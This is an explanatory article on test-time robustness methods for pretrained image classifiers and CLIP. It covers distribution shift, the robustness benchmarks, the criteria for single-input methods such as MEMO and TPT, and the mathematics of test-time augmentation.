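# Test-time robustness methods for pretrained models and single inputs

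## Background: trained classifiers, distribution shift and how robustness is measured

Test-time robustness methods make an already trained machine-learning model more reliable on unfamiliar data by changing only how it processes the one input it is given. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) gave the group its name. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows.

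### Classifiers, gradient steps and entropy

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values $x$ of an image and outputs a probability for each class it knows. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The classifier computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations, whose adjustable constants are called parameters, or weights. ResNet-50, a network used in many robustness experiments, has about 25.5 million of them. A model with parameters $\theta$ is usually written $f_\theta$, and the probability it gives to class $y$ on input $x$ is written $p_\theta(y|x)$. Training sets the parameters, and they normally stay fixed afterwards, so the same image always produces the same probabilities.

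Training proceeds by gradient steps. The developers choose a loss, a number that is low when the outputs are good. For a labelled training image, that means the correct class has a high probability. The gradient of the loss gives, for every parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. One step moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

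$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, if a model has a single parameter $\theta$ with a starting value of 1 and a loss of $(\theta-3)^2$, the gradient is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to 1.4 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Training a real network repeats this update many times, changing millions of parameters at once.

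Nothing in the formula ties it to training. A user could take such a step on a finished model, just before it classifies a new image. What the user lacks is the correct label, so the loss has to come from the input and the model's own output. Many methods use entropy, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, an undecided prediction of (0.5, 0.5) has the maximum entropy, 0.693. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325, and a completely certain prediction has zero. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is about 6.9. Entropy doesn't measure correctness. If the classes are cat and dog, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have an entropy of 0.325, but only the first is right for a picture of a cat. Lowering a prediction's entropy therefore relies on the model already favoring the correct class.

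### Distribution shift

Researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on test images that resemble its training images. The data a model meets in use often differs from the data it trained on, and this difference is called distribution shift. For example, a model trained on images from one hospital's scanners may do worse on images from another's. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) mentions a case in Thailand, where classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, performed worse when health care providers used them in the field than they had in the laboratory.

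*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) formally defines distribution shift as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the source and target data, $p(x_t, y_t) \neq p(x_s, y_s)$. Most research on adapting models at test time deals with covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right label for any given input does not. For example, a blurred photo of a dog should still be labelled "dog". In label shift, the mix of classes changes, as when a clinic sees a higher proportion of sick patients than the training data contained. A single image provides very little information about this mix.

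The literature on image classifiers deals mainly with three kinds of trouble:

- Corruptions damage an otherwise ordinary image with noise, blur, fog or heavy compression.
- Natural shifts involve no damage at all. The picture is simply of an unfamiliar sort, such as a drawing, a tattoo or a photograph with a confusing background.
- Adversarial perturbations are the work of an attacker, who computes a small change to the pixels in order to make the model fail.

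Corruptions and adversarial perturbations can look alike, since both may amount to faint noise over a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate them by what one measures. Corruption robustness is an average, the probability of a correct answer over corruptions $c$ as they commonly occur:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\right]$$

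Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes $\delta$ within a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

A model can do well on inputs with random noise and still fail on a pattern of the same size that an attacker has designed to fool it, so good results on corruptions are not evidence of security.

### The test sets

Five test sets recur in this literature, all based on two older datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

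**ImageNet-C** measures robustness to corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity: three types of noise, four types of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they haven't seen before.

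The score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the error rate $E_{s,c}$ at severity $s$ of corruption $c$ first goes through a comparison with AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning that, averaged over corruption types, it made about 77% as many errors as AlexNet. On clean images it made only 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so its relative advantage over AlexNet was much smaller on corrupted images.

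mCE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different pipelines for the benchmark. When Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in a different codebase, its mCE was 80.6, nearly four points worse than the earlier figure for the same architecture. A method's gain over the baseline in the same paper is therefore more reliable than a comparison across papers.

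**CIFAR-10-C** is a smaller version of the same benchmark that applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10's test images. Papers generally report the plain error rate on it, without dividing by AlexNet's.

**CIFAR-10.1** is a set of about 2,000 new, uncorrupted test images for CIFAR-10. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, drawing the images from the larger collection CIFAR-10 came from and repeating the original selection procedure as closely as they could. All thirty models they tested were less accurate on the new images. Common networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best from 97.1% to 93.0%. The models' ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that years of competition had merely fitted them to the old test set. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), attributes the drops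 to slightly harder images. Because the set is small, sampling error alone is a little over one point in either direction at an accuracy near 90%, and a gain of half a point amounts to ten images.

**ImageNet-R** measures robustness to changes of style. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues gathered 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, sculptures and origami. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, so its training set contains few renditions. The score is the error rate, which for ResNet-50 was 7.9% on ordinary photographs from these 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions.

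**ImageNet-A**, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), consists of 7,500 unmodified photographs, again from 200 classes, selected because ResNet-50 models misclassified them. For the dragonfly class, the researchers started with 81,413 images. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a limit on repeats of the same misclassification left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand. They estimate that humans reach about 90% accuracy on the dataset, while DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, reached around 2%. The filter ran ten crops of each image through the ResNet-50s and discarded the image if the model classified any crop correctly. Methods that correct predictions by trying other crops should therefore gain little on ImageNet-A, at least when their model is a ResNet-50.

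### Why one score does not stand in for another

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues used several test sets to compare four common ways to build a more robust model. In the table, self-attention means extra layers that let distant parts of an image influence each other, and varied augmentation means training on heavily altered copies of the images.

| Change to the model or its training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
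|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | helps | helps | helps |
| Self-attention | helps | no clear help | helps |
| Varied augmentation | helps | helps | little help |
| Pretraining on more labelled images | helps | little help | helps |

Everything in the table helps on ImageNet-C, so a gain there is the least informative of the three. A plausible explanation for the pattern for augmentation is that classifiers rely heavily on texture, augmentation distorts texture, and both corruptions and drawings have unusual textures. Many of the failures on ImageNet-A instead involve context. For example, models associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. Altering the texture of the training images doesn't correct these associations.

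Researchers have disagreed about how well robustness to artificial corruptions predicts robustness to natural distribution shifts. A 2020 study by Taori and colleagues found that techniques which help on synthetic shifts often bring no consistent improvement on natural ones. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues responded with tests on 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, where every intervention that had helped on ImageNet-C helped again. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) finds that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others. These results can be reconciled, because performance on artificial blur is a fair guide to performance on real blur but a poor guide to how a model will handle photographs taken in another country, where the same augmentations barely helped.

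A high score on a robustness benchmark may show robustness, or only that the model saw similar images in training. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that noise, blur and compression are common in the huge image collections that developers now gather from the web, and that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off. The same doubt applies to ImageNet-R. One network's error on it fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images, and Instagram contains a lot of artwork. Li and colleagues responded with six deliberately bizarre distortions. In their 16-class test, a large model pretrained on web images classified 99.8% of clean pictures correctly, but only 24.6% of pictures covered in sticker-like patches of other images. Whether a test set counts as a distribution shift therefore depends on what the model was trained on, and the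 older benchmarks are most informative for models trained on ImageNet alone.

### CLIP

Several single-input methods apply to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text, so that matching pairs end up with similar lists. To classify an image, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." and CLIP compares the image with every sentence. In the notation of *Knowledge-Aware Prompt Tuning for Generalizable Vision-Language Models* (2023), with $\mathbf{x}$ for the image's numbers and $\mathbf{w}_i$ for those of the sentence about class $i$, the probability of that class is

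$$p(y=i|\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{w}_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. With $\tau$ at 0.01, similarities of 0.30 and 0.27 become probabilities of roughly 0.95 and 0.05. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly without having trained on ImageNet's labelled examples. The wording matters: using the sentence instead of the bare class name added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and combining 80 different sentences added another 3.5.

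### The two older routes to robustness

Training with more data, a larger network, altered copies of the images or adversarial examples can make a model more robust. Many users cannot do this because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the training may require heavy computation or data that is not public. OpenAI released CLIP's weights, so anyone can run the model, but training the largest version of one of its two designs took 18 days on 592 graphics processors. Keeping the network and fitting only a new final layer to labelled data takes less computation, but it can lower accuracy on other test sets. When Radford and colleagues fitted such a layer to ImageNet using CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points to 85.4%, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 1.9 points on ImageNet-A.

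The other route is to leave training unchanged and adapt the finished model to a batch of unlabelled test data. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, stress that this requires the trained model but not the original training data, an advantage where privacy rules protect that data, as in medicine. However, it requires enough test inputs, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the batch-based methods received 64 or 256 images at a time. Someone who wants an immediate answer for a single photograph has no such batch. A service that receives pictures from many unrelated users can easily fill one, but the images may have no shift in common.

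## What counts as a single-input method, and what does not

Zhang and colleagues reserve the name "test time robustness" for techniques that "operate directly on pretrained models and single test inputs". A shorter name for such a technique is a single-input method. They list two that existed before their own:

- Test-time augmentation runs the model on several altered copies of the input, such as crops, flips or colour changes, and averages the predicted probabilities.
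- Single-point batch-normalisation adaptation works on batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations by a mean and a variance. These layers normally use values stored during training. The technique moves the values part of the way towards those it measures on the test input.

MEMO changes the model's weights for each input. It takes a gradient step that makes the average prediction over altered copies of the input more certain, classifies the original input, and restores the original weights before the next one.

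Single-input methods fit the way people ordinarily use a classifier, where an input arrives and the model has to label it immediately. A developer can therefore replace the normal prediction step with a single-input method and leave the rest of the system unchanged. A method loses this advantage if it needs a specially trained model, has to wait for more inputs, or gives answers that depend on what it processed earlier.

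### Three tests

The definition breaks down into three tests, and a single-input method has to pass all of them:

1. No special training: the method works on models that developers trained in the usual way.
2. One input suffices: the method can make its prediction when only one test input has arrived.
3. Nothing carries over: the method keeps nothing from one test input for use on the next.

The last criterion isn't explicit in the short definition, but Zhang and colleagues specify that the model adapts to each test input and predicts on it independently. This requirement is needed because a method can take its inputs one at a time and still learn from all of them.

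Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, introduce notation that helps to make "nothing" precise. They distinguish two places where a method can store information. One is the set of adaptable parameters, $\phi_t$, as they stand when input number $t$ arrives. The other is an external memory, $s_t$, which might hold features of earlier images or running averages. With $\theta$ for the pretrained model and $x_t$ for the input, a general method has the form

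$$(s_{t+1}, \phi_{t+1}) = \mathcal{A}(s_t, \phi_t, x_t; \theta), \qquad \hat{y}_t = g(s_t, \phi_t, x_t; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the rule that updates the stored information and $g$ is the rule that produces the prediction $\hat{y}_t$. Nothing carries over if both stores return to their starting values, $s_0$ and $\phi_0$, before every input. Any temporary change that the method makes for the sake of $x_t$ then counts as part of $g$, and the prediction becomes

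$$\hat{y}_t = g(s_0, \phi_0, x_t; \theta)$$

No other test input appears on the right-hand side. Someone could shuffle the test set, delete half of it or spread it over a hundred computers, and every remaining image would get the same prediction as before. (Many methods choose their altered copies at random, so two runs may differ slightly. The predictions match exactly only if each image has its own fixed random seed.)

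For example, suppose a program labels a photo "dark" when its brightness is below the average of the photos before it. A photo with a brightness of 40 is dark if it follows photos of 70 and 90, but not if it follows photos of 10 and 20. The program handles one photo at a time and never changes its rule, yet its answer depends on earlier photos through the running average it stores. A fixed threshold of 50, chosen before the first photo arrived, would remove this dependence.

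The order of the inputs can make a large difference. In *THE BATCH SIZE CAN BE ONE*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that keep updating the model on corrupted ImageNet images, first shuffled and then sorted by class. One method, EATA, averaged 38.2% accuracy on the shuffled images and 30.8% on the sorted ones. A single-input method would get the same score in both orders, apart from small differences due to random copies.

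### Methods that need special training

Robust training happens before any test input arrives. AugMix, for example, trains a model on blends of randomly altered versions of each image, and adversarial training adds adversarial perturbations to the training images. At test time the model processes each input as usual, so these techniques cannot use any information from that input.

However, a single-input method may start from a robustly trained model, because the first test excludes only methods that require a particular kind of training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, applied MEMO to networks that other researchers had trained with AugMix. They also used AugMix's image alterations to make MEMO's copies at test time, including for models that had never trained on them.

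Test-time training, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a harder case because it does adapt to the test input and can work with only one. It relies on an auxiliary task that needs no human labels. In the original version, a program rotates an image and the model has to predict the rotation. The network has three groups of parameters: a shared part $\theta^e$, a part $\theta^m$ for the main task of naming the object, and a part $\theta^a$ for the auxiliary task. In the notation of Xiao and Snoek, training on source images $x_s$ with labels $y_s$ minimises the sum of two losses:

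$$\min_{\theta^e,\theta^m,\theta^a} \mathcal{L}^m(x_s, y_s; \theta^e, \theta^m) + \mathcal{L}^a(x_s; \theta^e, \theta^a)$$

For a test image $x_t$, only the auxiliary loss is available, because the program knows how far it rotated the image but not what the image shows. Test-time training therefore adjusts the shared part alone, starting from its trained value:

$$\theta^e_t = \arg\min_{\theta^e} \mathcal{L}^a(x_t; \theta^e, \theta^a_s)$$

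It then names the object using the new shared part $\theta^e_t$ and the old main part $\theta^m_s$. The hope is that getting better at judging a foggy image's orientation also helps the network extract more useful features for recognising the object in it.

Joint training makes this hope reasonable, because if the two tasks hadn't shared features from the start, a change that helped with rotation could easily damage the features the main task relies on. A user also can't attach a rotation head to a finished ResNet-50 and use it right away. The new head would have random weights, and its gradients would contain no useful information until someone had trained it. Zhang and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with Sun and colleagues' recipe, but left test-time training out of their ImageNet comparison, partly because training state-of-the-art models that way would have taken too much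 computation.

Some later methods go further and train the model for the adaptation step itself. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training includes a rehearsal of what will happen at test time. Tailoring, for example, trains a model to do well on the main task after a step on an unsupervised loss. In simplified form, with a single gradient step, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}^m\big(x_s, y_s;\; \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^a(x_s;\theta)\big)$$

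The inner expression is the adapted model, and the outer loss measures how well it classifies. MT3 uses the same approach to prepare a model for adaptation to a single unlabelled image. Such methods may use the test input more effectively than methods that must start from an existing pretrained model, but they don't help someone who has downloaded an ordinary classifier.

### Methods that need a batch

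Tent leaves training alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *TENT*, adapt a finished network by changing only its normalisation layers, which apply two operations to each channel of activations:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\bar{x} + \beta$$

The first operation centres and rescales the activations using a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Tent discards the values stored during training and computes new ones from the current batch of test images. The second operation applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which Tent updates by taking a gradient step to lower the entropy of its predictions. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images on ImageNet and 128 on smaller datasets.

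Tent needs a batch for two reasons. First, a mean and variance computed from one image partly reflect what the image shows, such as a large area of blue sky, and a batch averages much of this out. Second, the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by giving all the probability to whichever class already leads, right or wrong. This is harder with a batch because the same scales and shifts have to work for all the images.

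By default, Tent also keeps its changes from one batch to the next. It predicts a batch's labels before updating the scales and shifts, so each gradient step can help only later batches. This saves computation because each image needs only one pass through the network. For the step to benefit the same batch, the images have to go through the network again.

Whether a method counts as single-input depends on how it is run as well as on its loss function. Small changes to the procedure can make Tent a single-input method. Zhang and colleagues ran a version that takes one image at a time, mixes that image's statistics with the stored ones, lowers the entropy of its prediction and resets the model afterwards. This version gained little over adjusting the statistics alone. MEMO would stop being a single-input method if its weight changes accumulated. When Zhang and colleagues tried this in preliminary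 experiments, the model tended to end up giving every input the same label with complete confidence.

### Methods that keep a memory

A method can also depend on earlier inputs without changing any of the model's parameters. TDA, a method for CLIP, caches the features of test images that CLIP classified with high confidence, grouped by predicted class. It compares each new image's features with the cached ones and adds the similarity scores to CLIP's class scores. A second, negative cache lowers the scores of classes that are easy to confuse with the right one. In the notation above, $\phi$ stays fixed while $s$, which starts empty, can hold hundreds of features by the thousandth image.

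Other methods in Huang and colleagues' survey store a summary of earlier images instead of their features. DoTA keeps a running estimate of how each class's features are distributed, and OnZeta estimates how common each class is in the stream, neither of which can be estimated from a single image.

SAR also takes one image at a time, but it carries its weight updates over from one image to the next. It skips images classified as unreliable and updates the normalisation parameters on the rest. Running such a method with a batch size of one avoids the wait for a batch, but earlier images still influence later predictions.

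Some CLIP methods pass all three tests. For each image, TPT tunes a prompt, which is a set of adjustable numbers placed before each class name, and then resets it. ZERO takes a vote on the label among the altered copies of the image on which CLIP is most confident. MTA looks for the point around which the copies' features cluster. Huang and colleagues group TPT separately from ZERO and MTA because only TPT updates parameters. That distinction is useful to someone concerned about the amount of computation, but it doesn't separate single-input methods from the rest. HisTPT, for example, updates prompts as TPT does but also draws on a history of earlier prompts.

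The table applies the tests to the methods discussed so far. A single-input method has "no" in each of the three middle columns.

| Method | Needs special training | Needs a batch | Keeps information for later inputs | Single-input method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | no | no | no | yes |
| Single-point batch-normalisation adaptation | no | no | no | yes |
| MEMO | no | no | no | yes |
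| TPT, ZERO, MTA | no | no | no | yes |
| Tent on one image, with a reset after each | no | no | no | yes |
| AugMix and adversarial training | yes | no | no | no |
| Test-time training, with a reset after each image | yes | no | no | no |
| Tailoring, MT3 | yes | no | no | no |
| Normalisation statistics from a batch | no | yes | no | no |
| Tent with a reset after each batch | no | yes | no | no |
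| Tent, default form | no | yes | yes | no |
| TDA | no | no | yes | no |
| SAR with a batch size of one | no | no | yes | no |

### Borderline cases

Some single-input methods do not work on every model. MEMO needs a model whose parameters the user can change and whose output probabilities are differentiable with respect to those parameters. Standard neural networks meet both conditions, but outside users cannot run MEMO on a commercial service that returns only its answers. Test-time augmentation only requires sending the model altered copies of the input and averaging the probabilities it returns.

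Single-point batch-normalisation adaptation works only on networks with batch-normalisation layers. It did not apply to the network Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, which followed Sun and colleagues' design and had group normalisation instead. The technique still belongs in the category because batch normalisation, unlike a rotation head, is common in networks trained for ordinary purposes.

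What counts as special training may change, though. TTT-MAE, a descendant of test-time training, gets its auxiliary task from a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs hidden parts of an image. If developers routinely published classifiers with a matching reconstruction head, a user could adapt them to a single image without any further training, and the method's requirement would no longer seem special. CLIP is already such a case, since prompt tuning depends on a text encoder that most image classifiers don't have.

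Some methods also need information about the training data. Single-point adaptation uses the mean and variance stored during training, which come inside the model file, so the user needs nothing extra. TTT++, another method based on test-time training, aligns the distribution of features at test time with the distribution from training. This requires a summary of the training features. If the developer hasn't published one, the user can't compute it without the training data. OriTTA, by Hwang and colleagues, avoids this problem by generating an artificial image for each class. It starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the model classifies the image as that class with high confidence. The features of these images roughly indicate where the real training features lay. This preparation uses only the model and finishes before any test input arrives, so it would be acceptable in a single-input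 method. OriTTA doesn't qualify as one because of what it does afterwards.

Some methods use a second pretrained model. DiffTPT tunes prompts as TPT does but creates some of its altered copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Several purification methods, which clean up an image before an unchanged classifier receives it, also use a generator. As long as the second model stays fixed, the prediction is still a function of one input, and the method passes all three tests. These methods are harder to compare with MEMO or test-time augmentation, because the second model may have been trained on images that the classifier was not, and some of the gain could come from that extra training data.

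Somebody also has to choose settings such as the learning rate. For MEMO, Zhang and colleagues searched over learning rates, numbers of gradient steps and the weight of the stored normalisation statistics. They judged the options on labelled images with four corruptions that CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C reserve for validation, separate from the 15 in the test, so they used labels for tuning even though MEMO needs none when it classifies an image. They then used the same settings on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A without further tuning. The choice of settings can matter a good deal. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with TPT, the gap between the best and worst learning rates reached 5.3 percentage points. A method tuned this way can still count as single-input, because its settings are fixed in advance and are the same for every input, but it is misleading to describe its results as the product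 of one image and an untouched model.

The way a user chooses a setting can make a method depend on other test inputs again. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes skipping adaptation when CLIP's predictions on altered copies of an image agree with its prediction on the original. The agreement score uses only that image, so if the user sets the score threshold for skipping beforehand, the decision doesn't depend on other images. But if the user chooses the threshold to skip exactly 85% of a particular test set, the decision for each image depends on the scores of all the others.

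### "Fully test-time" and "episodic"

No existing name for a group of similar methods quite matches this category. Wang and colleagues introduced "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that need only a finished model and unlabelled test data. "Fully" distinguishes these methods from test-time training, which also adapts during testing but must first alter the training loss. The term therefore matches the criterion of no special training, but it allows any number of inputs and allows changes to carry over between them. Tent is fully test-time even though it uses batches and never has to reset.

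Liang and colleagues come closer with "test-time instance adaptation". They use the term for the single-input case of a broader class of methods, in which predictions for one batch don't depend on those for any other. But the term describes the form of the test data, so it doesn't exclude methods that require special training. They also treat test-time augmentation as related to test-time adaptation but separate from it, because it generally doesn't address distribution shift explicitly. Zhang and colleagues, however, count it as an early test-time robustness method.

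The most common label today is "episodic". In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues divided test-time adaptation into online methods, which use knowledge from earlier inputs, and episodic methods, which treat each input independently. The definition of episodic matches two of the three tests. Their examples are MEMO, which needs no special training, and test-time training, which does, so an episodic method won't necessarily work on a downloaded classifier.

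In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the episodic version of Tent resets the model after each batch of 64 images rather than after each image. No information passes between batches, but the images within a batch share normalisation statistics and a gradient step, so the prediction for one image could change if the other 63 were different.

The interval between resets is much longer in Hwang and colleagues' October 2026 paper. All the methods in it process one image at a time and make one update per image. In the protocol they call "episodic", the model returns to its original weights when the type of corruption changes. Each corruption has 50,000 images in the ImageNet experiments, so a model may have accumulated updates from 49,999 of them by the time it reaches the last. The "continual" protocol runs through all fifteen corruptions without a scheduled reset. Resetting at a change of corruption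 also requires knowing when the change happens, which is often impossible outside a benchmark.

OriTTA stores information in a memory as well as in the weights. The memory holds one image for each class, initially an artificial one, which is replaced when the model assigns a test image to that class with low enough entropy. With a batch size of one, OriTTA revisits some of the stored images every 30 steps and adjusts the model to keep their features close to fixed target points. It also periodically classifies the stored images with the current model, and if more than a quarter of them fall into a single class, it restores the original weights and the artificial images. This reset guards against collapse, and its timing depends on earlier inputs. OriTTA therefore isn't a single-input method under either protocol, even with a batch size of one.

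*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses "episodic" in yet another sense, to mean that images arrive one at a time, even though earlier images still affect the result. Its method, SubTTA, finds the main directions in which the features of test images vary and aligns them with the main directions of CLIP's text features. It normally estimates the image directions from batches, combined with a running average. A single image supplies only one feature vector, and therefore one direction, but Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy suffered with fewer than 64 directions. For their episodic experiment, they replaced the batch with a memory bank of recent test features. In their limitations, they write that SubTTA isn't immediately applicable to the "strictly episodic setting" without some way to accumulate earlier samples.

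## Averaging predictions over altered copies of the input

Test-time augmentation, the simplest single-input method, takes four steps:

1. Draw a number of views, which are altered copies of the input.
2. Run the unchanged model on each view to get a list of class probabilities.
3. Average the lists, class by class.
4. Answer with the class that has the highest average probability.

The averaged list is the marginal prediction. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of possible alterations, Zhang and colleagues write it as

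$$\bar{p}_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A})}\left[p_\theta(y|a(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_\theta(y|a_i(x))$$

The expectation is the average over every alteration in the set, with each one equally likely. There are usually far too many to try them all, so the user draws $B$ at random and computes the sum on the right.

The practice goes back at least to AlexNet, the 2012 network that later became the baseline for ImageNet-C. To classify a test image of 256 by 256 pixels, AlexNet averaged its probabilities over five patches of 224 by 224 pixels, taken from the four corners and the centre, and the mirror image of each. The network had also trained on random patches of this size and their mirror images, so the ten views resembled its training data. Researchers call this multi-crop evaluation, and test-time augmentation extends it to other alterations.

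### A worked example

Suppose a model has to choose between "cat" and "dog", and the user draws three views of one photo:

| View | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model predicts "cat" for two of the three views, but the averaged prediction is "dog" because one confident prediction outweighs the two mild ones. With the first two rows fixed, the averaged prediction is "dog" whenever the third view's probability for "cat" is below 0.35.

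Whether averaging improves the prediction depends on why the model is so confident on view 3. The crop may have removed a distracting background, in which case the average corrects a mistake. But it may have cut off the animal's head, and then the average replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A majority vote would have chosen "cat", and some later methods use a vote, or discard some views before averaging.

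### Why averaging can help

Averaging helps when the model makes different mistakes on different views. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, work this out for a small case with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and two views. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer on the original image, $f_A(x)$ its answer on one altered view, and $y$ the true label. The combined prediction is the average, $\tilde{f} = \frac{1}{2}(f + f_A)$, which is zero when the two answers differ. They measure risk by a scaled squared error:

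$$\mathcal{R}(g) = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(g(x)-y)^2\right]$$

A right answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and a tie costs 1/4. Expanding the squares gives the change in risk from adding the altered view:

$$\mathcal{R}(\tilde{f}) - \mathcal{R}(f) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathbb{E}[fy] - \mathbb{E}[f_A y]\right)}_{\text{accuracy gap}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{8}\left(\mathbb{E}[f f_A] - 1\right)}_{\text{diversity term}}$$

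The formula is easier to read in terms of error rates. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of the original images and $\varepsilon_A$ of the altered ones, and its two answers differ on a share $d$, the change in risk equals

$$\frac{\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

The model is usually somewhat less accurate on altered images, which raises the risk of the averaged prediction. Disagreement between its answers on the original and altered images lowers the risk, so averaging helps if the disagreement rate $d$ is more than twice the difference in error rates. For example, suppose the model is wrong on 20% of the originals and 24% of the altered images, and its answers differ on 12%. The accuracy gap adds 0.02 and the diversity term subtracts 0.03, so the risk falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

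This result depends heavily on the assumption that a tie has a loss of only 1/4. If a user has to name a class and settles ties with a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, the error rate is the average of $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_A$. In the example, that is 22%, which is worse than using the original image alone. With two hard votes, then, the benefit of diversity comes entirely from the choice of loss.

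Test-time augmentation can reduce errors only if it uses more than two views or combines probabilities instead of hard votes. If a model erred independently on 20% of views, a majority vote over three views would be wrong 10.4% of the time. However, views of one photo are far from independent, because they share the same object, lighting and corruption.

A similar split holds for probabilities, with any number of classes and views. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct class on view $i$, and $\bar{p}$ the average of these values. Then

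$$(1-\bar{p})^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(1-p_i)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-\bar{p})^2$$

The squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the views' predictions minus the spread of those predictions. It therefore cannot exceed the views' average error, but it can exceed the error on the original image. If the animal in the worked example is a cat, the views' average error is 0.42 and the spread is 0.06, so the marginal prediction's error is 0.36, compared with 0.16 for view 1 alone.

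Bai and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how the two effects compare in practice. Their models receive one labelled example of each of five unfamiliar classes and assign a test image to the class it most resembles. The researchers added one altered copy of each labelled example and of the test image, and averaged the features of original and copy instead of the probabilities. Accuracy for one model depended strongly on where the copies came from:

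| Extra copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Ordinary edits (rotations, warps, colour changes) | 57.9% |
| Variant of the image from a diffusion model | 67.1% |
| A different real photo of the same kind of object | 78.0% |

The ordinary edits apparently reduced accuracy more than the diversity they added improved it. A second real photo contains new information about the object, but a single-input method doesn't have one. The diffusion model's variants fall between ordinary edits and a second real photo, and part of their benefit may come from the many images that model trained on.

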